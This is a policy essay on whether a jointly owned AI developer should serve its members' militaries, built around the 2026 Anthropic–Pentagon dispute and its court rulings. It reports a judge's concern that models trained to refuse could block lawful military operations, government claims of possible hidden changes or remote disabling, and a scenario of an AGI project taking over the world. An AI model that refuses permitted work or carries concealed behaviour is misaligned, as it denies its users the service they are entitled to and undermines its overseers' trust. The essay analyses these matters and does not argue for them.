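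Members could save money by letting a military body adapt models that the civil body had trained. This would keep classified data and security-cleared staff out of the civil laboratory, and civilian researchers wouldn't have to take part in operations. But the civil body would have to either run the adapted models itself, which would involve it in the armies' daily work, or hand over the weights and no longer be able to see how they were used.

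## Anthropic and the Pentagon: a developer that refused two uses

In February 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, refused to drop two limits on how the US military could use them. This is the closest test so far of what happens when a frontier developer refuses its own government, though a private company differs in important ways from a jointly owned one. The European laboratories have not yet had to turn down a defence ministry.

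### The contract and the demand

Much of what is known about the negotiations comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Defense Department (since renamed the Department of War by the Trump administration) began using Claude Gov, a version for national security users. Anthropic received a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the department awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

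Anthropic was therefore willing to do some military work. Its usage policy for the department allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and even offensive cyber operations. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human control.

Once Anthropic had supplied Claude to the department or to a main contractor, it could not read the department's prompts, change the model or switch it off. It therefore could not enforce these two bans, and the argument was over a promise it had no means of checking. For practical purposes, the department already had what a member of a pooled body would get with a copy of the weights.

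In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Defense Department discussed putting Claude on the department's new platform, GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. From December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, so Anthropic was now asking for an exception to a general policy.

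### Why neither side gave way

Anthropic had a different reason for each ban. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. On surveillance, it thought the law was out of date, because AI makes it possible to watch Americans in ways legislators had not foreseen. For example, an agency may lawfully hold millions of scattered records that its staff could never read together, but a model could combine them into a profile of each person. A promise to stay within the law would not have met this concern. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it wished.

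The department mainly objected to a supplier setting limits at all. When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other vendors, none of which would ever hold a veto over it. In his view, the president and the American people, not company executives, decide what the armed forces do.

Michael also complained that Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the bans. He objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei told the department before the break that Anthropic had no objection to that use. Even so, a commander would want to know before an operation whether the supplier thinks its terms allow it.

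Michael has since described the restrictions more broadly. In a CNBC interview on 20 November, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. This doesn't match Lin's account, in which only two bans remained in dispute. Michael may have been thinking of the stricter terms for commercial customers, or interpreting the ban on autonomous warfare very broadly.

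### The break

At the February meeting Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the department would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label the government normally uses for companies tied to foreign adversaries. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Together the threats implied that the company was both a danger to national security and essential to it. On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

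The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the department and other agencies that relied on it. Soon afterwards Hegseth announced the designation and barred anyone who did business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this barred a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude to answer customer emails. On 4 March Anthropic received formal notices under two separate laws.

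The government kept dealing with Anthropic anyway. That same morning Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close here" on contract language. In April White House officials discussed working with the company on its new Mythos model, and the press reported that the NSA had begun using it. According to a CNBC report relayed by Freedom Bunker, the Pentagon also used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

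### Two laws, two courts

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, one in California and one in Washington. The wording of the second law comes from National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Court | District court (Judge Lin) | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court (three judges) |
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, on sensitive military computer systems | Section 4713, from a 2018 law on federal purchasing |
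| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Other measures challenged | Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors | None |
| Early ruling | 26 March: blocks the measures | 8 April: leaves the designation in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by 2–1 |

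Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Her evidence included the officials' own words. Hegseth had attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael, in the four-page memo that was the only analysis behind the designation, had cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. Lin also found that the department had punished Anthropic without giving it a chance to respond, and that the company was not an "adversary" under the law. That law did not let Hegseth forbid contractors to do unrelated business with Anthropic.

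Lin's ruling was a narrow victory for Anthropic. It protected the company's right to criticise the department publicly and to compete for federal work. But Lin accepted that the department could choose any AI supplier it liked, so the ruling did not entitle Anthropic to keep its contract while refusing a term. If Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly, its free-speech claim would have been much weaker.

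The Washington judges were more deferential from the start. In April they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage the military's access to AI in wartime, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*. Under the early rulings, Anthropic was excluded from Pentagon contracts but could work for other agencies. Defence contractors could use Claude outside their Pentagon work.

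In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the designation. He read "manipulate" as covering changes made with good intentions, so it didn't matter why Anthropic had restricted its model. Unlike Lin, he rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term and not for its views on AI policy, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. He also thought the department had notified the company promptly and let it contest the decision.

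The wording of the two laws explains much of the split, but the courts also disagreed about officials' motives. They were also reviewing different measures, which probably contributed. Lin reviewed a ban that covered the whole government, including agencies with no national security role, and a boycott that reached far beyond military systems. The Washington judges had to consider only whether the department could keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it.

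### Restrictions built into the model

Katsas relied heavily on how developers make their models refuse requests. They train the models to refuse, so the tendency is part of the weights and is present wherever the model runs. He pointed out that such restrictions had already stopped Claude from fulfilling some government users' requests. Since Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", he wrote, the department could reasonably fear that a defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes him on the "deeply sobering prospect" of models shutting down and causing operations to fail.

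The California record includes one fairly mild refusal. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which declined some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the government to fix this, and Lin saw no sign that the agency suspected malice or was unhappy with the result.

Michael's memo had made the more alarming claim that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it can't access a model once the military has deployed it, and the government offered nothing to rebut this. It argued instead that a future version might contain a hidden change. Lin replied that the department tests each version before using it. The government also conceded that Claude's technology was no riskier than that of any other "black box" model.

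There was thus no evidence of a remote off-switch, but Katsas's concern doesn't depend on one. A model that has learned to refuse can do so on a closed network that its developer has never seen. Testing reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because a war will produce situations that testers didn't try. At the oral argument in May, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

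The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's competitors, because they also train their models to refuse some requests. A supplier that accepts an "any lawful use" clause may still deliver a model that refuses a lawful order. Anthropic had announced which uses it wouldn't support, so the department at least knew where to expect trouble. If a supplier trained in the same limits without disclosing them, the department would find it harder to plan around them but would have less reason to designate the supplier.

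Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress passed the 2018 law to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries and did not have in mind an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. She described a contractor's choice under the majority's reading: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

The administration has meanwhile extended its position to all suppliers. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a presidential memo in June required them to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that the armed forces depend on.

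### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, either with the same three judges or with the full court. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. It also argued that the majority had let Hegseth bypass the law's requirements for notice and a chance to respond, on the grounds that the lapse was harmless because a response wouldn't have changed his mind. Its other two arguments were that the majority had departed from the court's earlier decisions on due process and had ignored plain evidence of retaliation.

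A week later 17 former national security officials filed a brief in support, according to MeriTalk. They included Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, and two former national security advisers, Jake Sullivan and Susan Rice. They pointed out that Hegseth announced the designation four days before he made the formal determination, and called this "the hallmark of pretext". They also argued against the ruling on security grounds, saying that if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation, developers will have less reason to build safeguards, and the government may lose access to strong models such as Mythos while competing with China.

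The best-known signatories served Democratic presidents, which may reduce their influence with some judges, but the point about timing rests on public dates. Those dates show that the decision came before the paperwork, though the department may still have had a real worry about Claude, since Michael had been arguing with Amodei over the restrictions for months.

The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question broad enough for the full court, according to Foretek (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case anyway, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of early December, the full court does not appear to have decided whether to take the case, and the designation remains in force.

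### What rivals accepted, and what refusal cost

OpenAI announced its own deal to supply the Pentagon within hours of the break. Amodei told his staff in a memo, which The Information published, that the "safety layer" OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on was "safety theater". If there was such a layer, OpenAI had also wanted some kind of safeguard, but an angry competitor's memo is poor evidence of how well it works. OpenAI and the department's other new suppliers probably accepted "any lawful use" in their contracts, given Hegseth's January instruction.

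Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic against the department, according to the docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

No court has confirmed Anthropic's figures for its losses. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50–100%, and its total revenue for 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars". Lin blocked the widest measures within a month, so this estimate mostly describes losses that her ruling prevented. Anthropic also says the Pentagon's designation has cost it billions in lost business.

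Some smaller effects are better documented. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the measures. One partner that had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, a civil agency.

Despite the dispute, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, the most ever raised in a listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The company had enough civilian customers to do without the Pentagon's business. The Pentagon also coped without Anthropic. Constantin reports that its chief technology officer said in September that it had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models.

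### One host government or several

Anthropic, like SWIFT, had no treaty immunity. Such immunity could protect a pooled AI body from an order like the one Hegseth threatened under the Defense Production Act, but it would not oblige anyone to buy from that body. Most of the harm Anthropic reports came from the US government telling its own agencies and contractors to stop using Claude, and any member government could do the same to a pooled body.

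Anthropic won in California as an American company with constitutional rights, but a body owned by governments, most of them foreign, could hardly count on the same rights in an American court. A European developer has less legal protection to appeal to, because the EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. As Constantin points out, a European laboratory that refused such a use would be relying on its contract.

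Hegseth threatened to exclude Anthropic or force it to comply, and he could choose exclusion because other companies were ready to replace it. If large training runs were banned everywhere except at a jointly owned developer, a defence ministry could not replace that developer in this way, so it would have to accept a refusal or find a way to force the developer to comply.

No other government backed Anthropic when it faced this pressure. In a jointly owned developer, the other members would have money and computing at stake and could object together, as the space station's partners did in 1987. But their support would depend on the request, and some might want the same service for their own forces. The United States could also approve many requests by itself under Forethought's voting rules, so it would have less need to punish the developer from outside.

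A developer with several members faces a difficulty that Anthropic didn't. A company that refuses its only host government can say it would refuse anyone else too. But suppose a pooled body helps Poland plan its air defences and then declines to help the United States plan a strike on Iran. The body may see a difference between defence and attack, but Washington could conclude that the European members had used it to obstruct an American war.

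Anthropic reduced this problem by objecting to kinds of use. Amodei stressed that the company had never objected to particular military operations. A jointly owned developer could do the same, and a ban on fully autonomous weapons would be fairly easy to adopt because it can apply to every member in the same way.

Anthropic's ban on surveillance would not carry over to a jointly owned developer. Anthropic ruled out mass surveillance of Americans but allowed the department to analyse foreign intelligence, which is a natural distinction for an American company. In a jointly owned developer, every member's citizens are foreigners to all the other members. Germany would hardly accept a rule that protected Americans from surveillance with the developer's models but let American agencies use them on Germans. A rule that protected the residents of all member states would be fairer, but it would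 restrict the US government more than Anthropic's ban did, because it would limit intelligence work that the government considers lawful.

Exceptions would also be harder to handle. Michael objected to calling one American company during an operation. A call to a jointly owned developer could reveal the operation to staff from other countries, and also to their governments if the council had to vote. The members would do better to agree on any exceptions in advance.

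Restrictions built into a shared model would probably cause more distrust than Anthropic's did. MacAskill wants the members to agree on limits in the model spec, and the developer would have to train most of these into the model. Any defence ministry could then worry, as Katsas did, that the model would fail in use. It could also worry that another member had asked for the restriction that caused the failure. The body could reduce these fears by publishing the limits and letting each member test new versions.

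Updates would remain a problem. If every member copied the American memo of June and demanded approval before anyone modified a model its forces relied on, the body might need the consent of a dozen governments to fix one fault. It could update only its other users, but the armed forces would then still be using a version with a known fault.

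## What the cases share, and what granting or refusing leads to

The table compares the seven cases. Intelsat and Inmarsat count as one, and so do the European programmes.

| Case | Who asked, and how | Rule | Who interpreted it | What happened | Cost to the institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | No known request for military work; from 2022, pressure to cut ties with Russia | No "work for military requirements"; duty to publish | The Council of member states | Ended cooperation with Russia, kept the Dubna institute | Lost Russian partners; criticism over Dubna |
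| Intelsat and Inmarsat | Armed forces, by buying ordinary service | Intelsat: no military use of specialised services. Inmarsat: "exclusively for peaceful purposes" | Intelsat: at first, each operator's national law. Inmarsat: the organisation | Armed forces used both; Inmarsat relaxed its rule | None reported |
| Space station | US Defense Department, with a threat to go on alone | "Peaceful purposes", undefined | The owner of each module | The US kept its right and used it little | A two-month halt in talks and part of a longer delay |
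| UNSCOM | US intelligence agencies, by lending staff and equipment | A UN mandate to disarm Iraq | Its chairman, who did not always know what the lenders did | The US kept some of the intelligence for itself | Credibility; the UN replaced it in 1999 |
| SWIFT | US Treasury, by subpoena | Searches only against terrorism | The Treasury, with overseers who could block searches | Bulk data went to the Treasury, later under a treaty | Legal disputes and a rebuilt network |
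| European programmes | Governments and the European Commission, through budgets and new laws | "Exclusively peaceful purposes" (ESA); civil focus (Horizon Europe) | Ministers and lawmakers | ESA took on defence work; the next research programme may follow | None visible so far |
| Anthropic | US Defense Department, through contract terms and then threats | Two bans in the company's usage policy | Anthropic; later, courts ruled on the penalties | Anthropic refused and the department blacklisted it | Lost business, which the company puts at billions of dollars |

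### Patterns and exceptions

Governments accepted refusal most easily when they could get help elsewhere. CERN's members had weapons laboratories, and Intelsat's members could launch military satellites. The US Treasury had no good substitute for SWIFT's records, so it compelled SWIFT to hand them over. But having alternatives didn't always make a government more accepting. The Defense Department barely needed the space station, yet it risked the partnership to keep the option of using it. It also punished Anthropic even though other AI companies were ready to take its place. A pooled AI body with a monopoly on frontier training would be closer to SWIFT's position, because governments would have no good substitute for it.

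When a rule was vague, the result depended on who interpreted it. Inmarsat and ESA both moved towards military work without changing their treaties. CERN's ban is more specific and has held. But no member is known to have pressed CERN for military work, so nobody knows whether the ban would have held against a member that pressed hard.

Many of the demands, including those on UNSCOM and SWIFT, never came to a vote of the members. The space station's partners and the European governments did negotiate openly.

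Secret use generally did more damage than agreed use. UNSCOM lost its credibility and SWIFT spent years in legal disputes, while ESA took on defence work by agreement and got a record budget. Anthropic is an exception, because its dispute was public most of the time and still harmed it considerably. SWIFT survived its scandal partly because banks could not easily do without it, whereas UNSCOM depended on cooperation that Iraq and the Security Council could both withhold.

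The largest contributor usually got most of what it wanted. However, the United States gave up its claim to veto work in its partners' space modules, and it had to negotiate with the EU after SWIFT moved European data out of America. In both cases the other side controlled something physical that the United States needed or could not reach, which gave it more leverage than votes alone would have.

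### Granting: whose adversaries count

Members of a pooled body may have different enemies, and some may be each other's rivals. South Korea controls a group of islets that Japan also claims, and both countries are founders in Forethought's design. If South Korea asked for a model to track ships around the islets, helping would in practice mean siding with it against Japan. MAGIC would face this problem far more often, because it is meant to include both the United States and China.

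Once one member has received help, the others will ask for the same. Suppose the body has one security-cleared team that needs three months to adapt a model for a member's intelligence service. Serving nine members in turn would take 27 months. Freely downloadable models would probably catch up with the original model well before the last member's turn, so the order of the queue would matter a great deal. With nine teams the body could serve every member at once, but it would then have a sizeable intelligence department.

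Equal service would also benefit some members more than others. The United States collects far more intelligence than New Zealand, so the same model would find more in American data. New Zealand might ask for a share of the results as compensation, and the body would then be negotiating intelligence exchanges between governments.

Some member governments would have to vote on requests they hadn't seen in full. A spy service won't describe its sources to all nine governments when it may be spying on some of them. In Forethought's design, the Five Eyes founders could discuss a request in full and give the other four members a summary. Those four could reasonably vote against anything they weren't allowed to read, but then urgent and justified requests would fail too. A small committee with clearances from all nine states would help, if the states could agree on members they all trusted.

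### Who is responsible if the help does harm

The fullest statement of the law is *Draft articles on the responsibility of international organizations, with commentaries* (2011), by the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body on international law. The articles apply to organisations with their own legal personality under international law. A body founded by treaty, such as Forethought's, would normally qualify. EFAI's planned non-profit laboratory might not, in which case national law would matter more.

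The simplest case is an operation by the body's own staff. Articles 6 and 8, as printed in the Centre for International Law's *2011 Draft Articles on the Responsibility of International Organizations* (2011), treat what employees do in their official capacity as the organisation's act, even if they exceed their instructions. For an engineer on loan from a government, Article 7 instead makes the organisation responsible if it has "effective control" over what the engineer does. By that test, the technicians who allegedly hid antennas in UNSCOM's camera network were probably acting for the United States.

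Supplying a model to an army falls under Article 14, on aid or assistance. The organisation is responsible if it knows the circumstances of the wrongful act and if the act would also be wrongful for the organisation itself. The International Law Commission refers to its rules for states, and the commentary on those rules adds that the helper must intend to facilitate the act and contribute to it significantly. Providing an account for translating procurement papers would fall far short of this. Adapting a model to choose targets for an air force would come much closer if the organisation knew that the air force was deliberately bombing hospitals.

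The Commission's example comes from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where UN peacekeepers supported the national army. In 2009 the UN's chief lawyer advised that the peacekeepers had to end their support for an operation, including logistical support, if they had reason to believe army units were breaking humanitarian, human rights or refugee law and protesting to the army did not stop it. A pooled body that followed the same advice might have to withdraw a model from a member's army in the middle of a war.

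Article 14 also gives a body a reason not to read its usage logs, because reading them makes it more likely to know what an army is doing, and so more likely to be responsible for helping. It could reduce its legal exposure by running the army's requests on hardware that hides them from staff, but then it couldn't enforce a rule against using its AI to choose targets.

Council approval can increase the organisation's responsibility too. Under Article 17, an organisation is responsible if it avoids its own obligations by authorising a member to do something the organisation could not lawfully do, and the member does it because of that authorisation. This applies even if the act is lawful for the member.

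A member state is not responsible for the organisation's wrongful acts merely because it belongs to the organisation or votes in accordance with its rules. British judges took a similar view in the 1980s, when creditors of the International Tin Council tried to collect its debts from the member states. But under Article 61, a state can be responsible if it uses an organisation to avoid its own obligations. A government barred by human rights law from running a mass surveillance programme could not escape responsibility by having the pooled body run it.

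The European Court of Human Rights applied a related principle in a case about ESA staff who wanted to sue in German courts. The court accepted the immunity Germany had granted ESA, but said that states can't escape their human rights duties by giving tasks and immunities to an international organisation. A pooled body would want similar immunity against subpoenas, so its founders would need to give people harmed by its work another way to complain.

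Few of these rules have been tested much. The Commission admits that many of its articles rest on limited practice and don't necessarily have the authority of its rules for states. Political blame would probably spread further than legal responsibility. A Dutch minister could correctly say that the Netherlands was not legally responsible for a strike planned with a jointly owned model, and still have trouble persuading parliament.

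### Data centres as military targets

In early March 2026, during the war that followed American and Israeli attacks on Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A third, in Bahrain, was damaged, reportedly by a drone that hit nearby. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed the facilities supported "the enemy's military and intelligence activities", but there is no public evidence that they did.

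Whether such a strike is lawful depends first on Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. It defines a military objective as an object that makes "an effective contribution to military action" and whose destruction, capture or neutralisation offers "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined the protocol, but they accept this definition as customary law, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*.

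A building is a lawful target only if it serves military action or its owner plans to use it that way; a contract with an army is not enough. According to Just Security's analysis, a data centre that runs or updates military AI during a war can be a target, but having trained a model before the war does not by itself make it one. A pooled body could therefore train a general model in Canada without making the Canadian machines a lawful target later, as long as it ran the army's version somewhere else.

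Sharing a facility with military users endangers civilian customers. The international lawyer Castellanos-Jankiewicz told The Intercept (2026) that, on the dominant view, the entire facility can become a military objective once it contributes effectively to military action. An attacker must still weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage. The International Committee of the Red Cross includes damage to the civilian parts of an indivisible building in that calculation, but the United States and Israel do not. If a hospital's servers shared a building with an air force's, the protection of the hospital's servers could depend on which view the attacker held.

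This is worse for a pooled body because its machines may sit in a country that has no part in the fighting. *Clouds of war* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, warns that a country at war might attack computing in neutral states to cut off its enemy's access. A New Zealand government that stayed out of an American war would have good reason to object if the body ran American targeting software near Auckland. The institute also asks whether civilian technicians could lose their protection from attack if their work amounted to taking a direct part in hostilities.

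Separate buildings for military work would reduce the danger. Just Security cites South Korea's dedicated defence data centre, and says an attack on it in 2017 left civilian data and services unaffected. A pooled body could put all of a member's military work in one building on that member's territory. This would protect the other hosts and their civilian customers, but it would also put the machines within reach of the government most likely to misuse them.

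Refusing military work would not protect a developer's data centres from drone strikes. The researcher Vincent Boulanin told Euronews (2026) that the Emirati site was very likely purely civilian and the strike therefore unlawful. The Just Security article does not draw that conclusion, because too little is public. The ICRC notes that attackers must treat a normally civilian object as civilian when in doubt. Public inspection of civil-only data centres would make it harder for an attacker to claim such doubt in good faith, though that helps only against an attacker that cares about the law.

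### How a supplier could become a government

If the body keeps granting requests, it will have to form its own views on its members' security. To decide whether to help South Korea, it has to judge how dangerous the dispute over the islets is. It might hire analysts to do this, and then attach conditions, such as helping with coastal defence only if South Korea runs fewer patrols near the islets. Members would start planning their armed forces around what the body was likely to approve. Each step would be reasonable, but together they would give a council of foreign governments considerable influence over whether a member could defend itself.

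Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes a much faster route. The first project to build AGI decides whom its systems obey. If those systems then improve themselves very quickly, the project might gain a large enough lead to disarm every other military power, and it would then in effect govern the world. This requires rapid progress that lasts a long time and stays inside one project, and the note leaves open whether that will happen. The slow route requires only that members depend on the body and that it keeps granting requests.

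A government can seize a company that becomes too powerful. The note points out that a government-led project lacks this check, and that a coalition with the whole chip supply chain would be harder for outsiders to restrain. The note therefore recommends a temporary arrangement with a fixed date for renegotiation. Forethought's draft treaty would require permanent terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first.

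Intelsat's temporary terms gave way to fairer ones, which is encouraging, but its members could use other satellites for their most important military links. If members' armies depended on a pooled AI body by the time its terms were renegotiated, each government would have to weigh better terms against the risk of losing service.

### Refusing: money, exit and rival programmes

A member whose request is refused can cut its funding. No member state in the seven cases is known to have cut its contribution because the institution refused military work, so there is little evidence about what would happen. The effect would depend on the member. In Forethought's design, the United States would invest $52 for every $15 from the other eight founders together. If it left, the eight would have to pay about four and a half times as much to replace its money, and would lose the half of the computing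 that is on American territory. The project would lose much less money if the Netherlands left, but the Dutch company ASML makes machines needed to produce the most advanced chips.

A member that leaves could restart its own AI programme. It would have a head start, because its engineers would have worked on the joint models and some of the body's computers might be in its territory. Other members would then have less reason to respect the training ban, and the race the body was supposed to prevent could begin again.

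If the joint project refused to build a national defence model, the United States might be able to build one itself without leaving the treaty. Under Forethought's draft treaty, a member may train a large model if the organisation approves it and can verify that the model will not meaningfully automate AI research. Approving such a run is not on the list of major decisions, so the United States could argue that its own majority is enough.

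The host state can act more directly, by ordering the body to comply, cutting its electricity or sending in the police. Under the International Law Commission's Article 60, a state that coerces an organisation is responsible for what it makes the organisation do, but only if the act would have been wrongful without the coercion. Pressure counts as coercion only if it leaves the organisation no effective choice. An order to adapt a model for lawful air defence would not make the state responsible under Article 60, although it might violate the body's immunity.

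A defence ministry that is refused could still use ordinary accounts covertly, by having a contractor buy access or by asking the interior ministry to translate its intercepts. The staff might notice unusual patterns, but a large government has many accounts and plenty of innocent reasons to translate Arabic or Russian. If a refusal only moves military work into civilian accounts, the body knows less about that work than it would under an honest contract.

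Governments will also object that unelected staff should not have a veto over national defence, as Hegseth did with Anthropic. This is a serious objection, and giving the decision to the council answers it only partly, because the council represents mostly foreign governments, and the Defense Department rejected that kind of veto over the space station. A ban written into the founding treaty is easier to defend, because each member's elected government would have accepted it before any particular request arose, and the staff would only be applying it. The treaty would need to be precise, since staff would still have to interpret unclear cases.

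### The case for helping with some requests

Cyber defence is the best candidate for an exception. If the body finds a flaw in software that a Canadian hospital uses, the repair can protect hospitals everywhere that run the same software, without anyone having to agree on who the enemy is. The body would probably already have the staff, because it would need much the same skills to protect its own weights.

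An intelligence service that learns of a flaw before it is repaired may prefer to keep it secret and use it against someone else. The body could prevent this by sending every finding first to the software's maker, then to all members at the same time once a repair exists. This would be a delayed version of CERN's duty to publish. Under this rule, a member could not ask for a private list of flaws, the form of cyber defence most easily turned into an attack.

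The exception should cover civilian systems, and military networks should be handled separately. Protecting a hospital's network is easy to justify, but in wartime, if the body defends the network an army uses to direct missiles, its data centre may be making an effective contribution to military action.

Members that gave up their own programmes can argue that refusing their requests is unfair. If a state stopped training frontier models because the treaty required it, the body can hardly tell that state's security services to buy from someone else. Luxembourg has a better claim than the United States, which would control most of the body's decisions and might be able to approve its own training runs. The argument supports giving a member roughly what it needs to defend itself, but not every weapon it might have built.

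If the body refused even these requests, the training ban would also be harder to keep. A government can explain to its voters that it gave up a national AI programme in exchange for reliable help against hackers, but it would find the ban much harder to defend if it got no help when someone attacked the power grid.

### One request under five rules

Suppose Canada belongs to a nine-state body, and its intelligence service has two million intercepted messages from 100,000 people. The service believes that ten of these people form a terrorist cell that may attack within weeks. It asks the body to adapt a model to the slang and languages in the messages and to pick out the likely members.

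If the model caught nine of the ten and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, it would flag about 1,000 innocent people, and fewer than one in a hundred of those flagged would belong to the cell. Reading the messages of about 1,009 people is much easier than reading those of 100,000, so the service would understandably want the list. But if 30% of the people live in other member states, those states would learn that a foreign service had marked about 300 of their innocent residents as possible terrorists, and they would want to know what Canada planned to do with the names.

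| Rule | Result for Canada | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Flat ban with publication, as at CERN | Refused, if the ban covers intelligence work | The founders, in advance |
| Peaceful-purposes clause, as at Inmarsat | Probably granted | Whoever interprets "peaceful" |
| Supplier decides, as at Anthropic | Granted or refused depending on whose messages they are | The body's managers |
| Outside vetting, as for SWIFT's data | Granted in part, starting from a known suspect | Independent vetters |
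| Separate military body, as France plans in Rennes | Refused by the civil body, perhaps granted by the other | The military body's members |

**A flat ban** is harder to apply than it looks. CERN's phrase "work for military requirements" might not cover catching terrorists at home, which is usually police work. Canada's case is even less clear because its signals-intelligence agency is a civilian organisation that answers to the defence minister. To settle the matter, a ban would have to name intelligence and counterterrorism. The body would then refuse, and Canada could use only what the body had published for everyone. A ban also makes no allowance for urgency. With an attack possible within weeks, officials would be strongly tempted to paste the messages into another ministry's account.

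**A peaceful-purposes clause** would probably let the request through. Looking for terrorists isn't aggression, so it counts as peaceful on the American reading. On the "non-military" reading, the answer could depend on whether the police or the army had collected the messages, though that makes no difference to the people whose messages they are. The clause also doesn't address privacy, so the purpose would be just as peaceful if Canada asked for the messages of ten million people.

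**If the supplier decides**, the managers would apply a usage policy. A Canadian version of Anthropic's policy would let the model read messages from Germans but not from Canadians. If the policy instead protected residents of every member state, the managers would have to refuse most of the request.

A supplier may also learn of a problem only after the customer has started using its service. In October 2025 Microsoft cut off an Israeli military intelligence unit, Unit 8200, from its cloud services. According to Just Security, the unit had reportedly used Microsoft's machines in the Netherlands to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls. A pooled body's managers might similarly learn of a problem from the news and stop the search partway through, perhaps days before an attack. Canada's government would then have to explain why foreign managers had stopped it.

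**Outside vetting** would narrow the request. SWIFT's overseers require evidence linking a target to terrorism before each search, so they would reject a sweep of 100,000 people. If Canada had evidence against one suspect who had exchanged messages with 40 others, the vetters could let the model read those conversations. At the same error rate, it would probably flag at most one innocent person. If it found a second suspect, the service could present the new evidence and search that person's contacts.

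This is by far the best result for the other 99,959 people, and it still gives Canada useful help. But it would miss any members of the cell who never contacted the suspect or the suspect's contacts. The vetters would also have to rely on evidence that Canada supplied. They would need clearances, and if they came from governments that shared in the results, they might approve requests as readily as Europol.

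**A separate military body** would let the civil laboratory refuse Canada's request while Canada still got help, and the laboratory's staff would never see the messages. But a military body like the one planned in Rennes would have no frontier model of its own, so the laboratory would have to hand over its model's weights and could no longer see how Canada's service used them. A body founded for defence might also say that a domestic terrorist cell is a police matter, so Canada could spend weeks being sent back and forth between the two.

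Suppose Canada finds the cell and learns that four of the cell's members are abroad. It gives their names to an ally, which kills them with a drone. Under the UN's advice in the Congo case, the body would have to stop helping if it had reason to believe that its help was supporting unlawful killings. But none of the five rules ensures that the body would learn of such killings. Even SWIFT's overseers see only the searches, not what the police or anyone else does with the leads. The founders could require the body's members to report how they use the results and make further help depend on the reports. An intelligence service would dislike this condition, and the body would have trouble checking whether the reports were complete.
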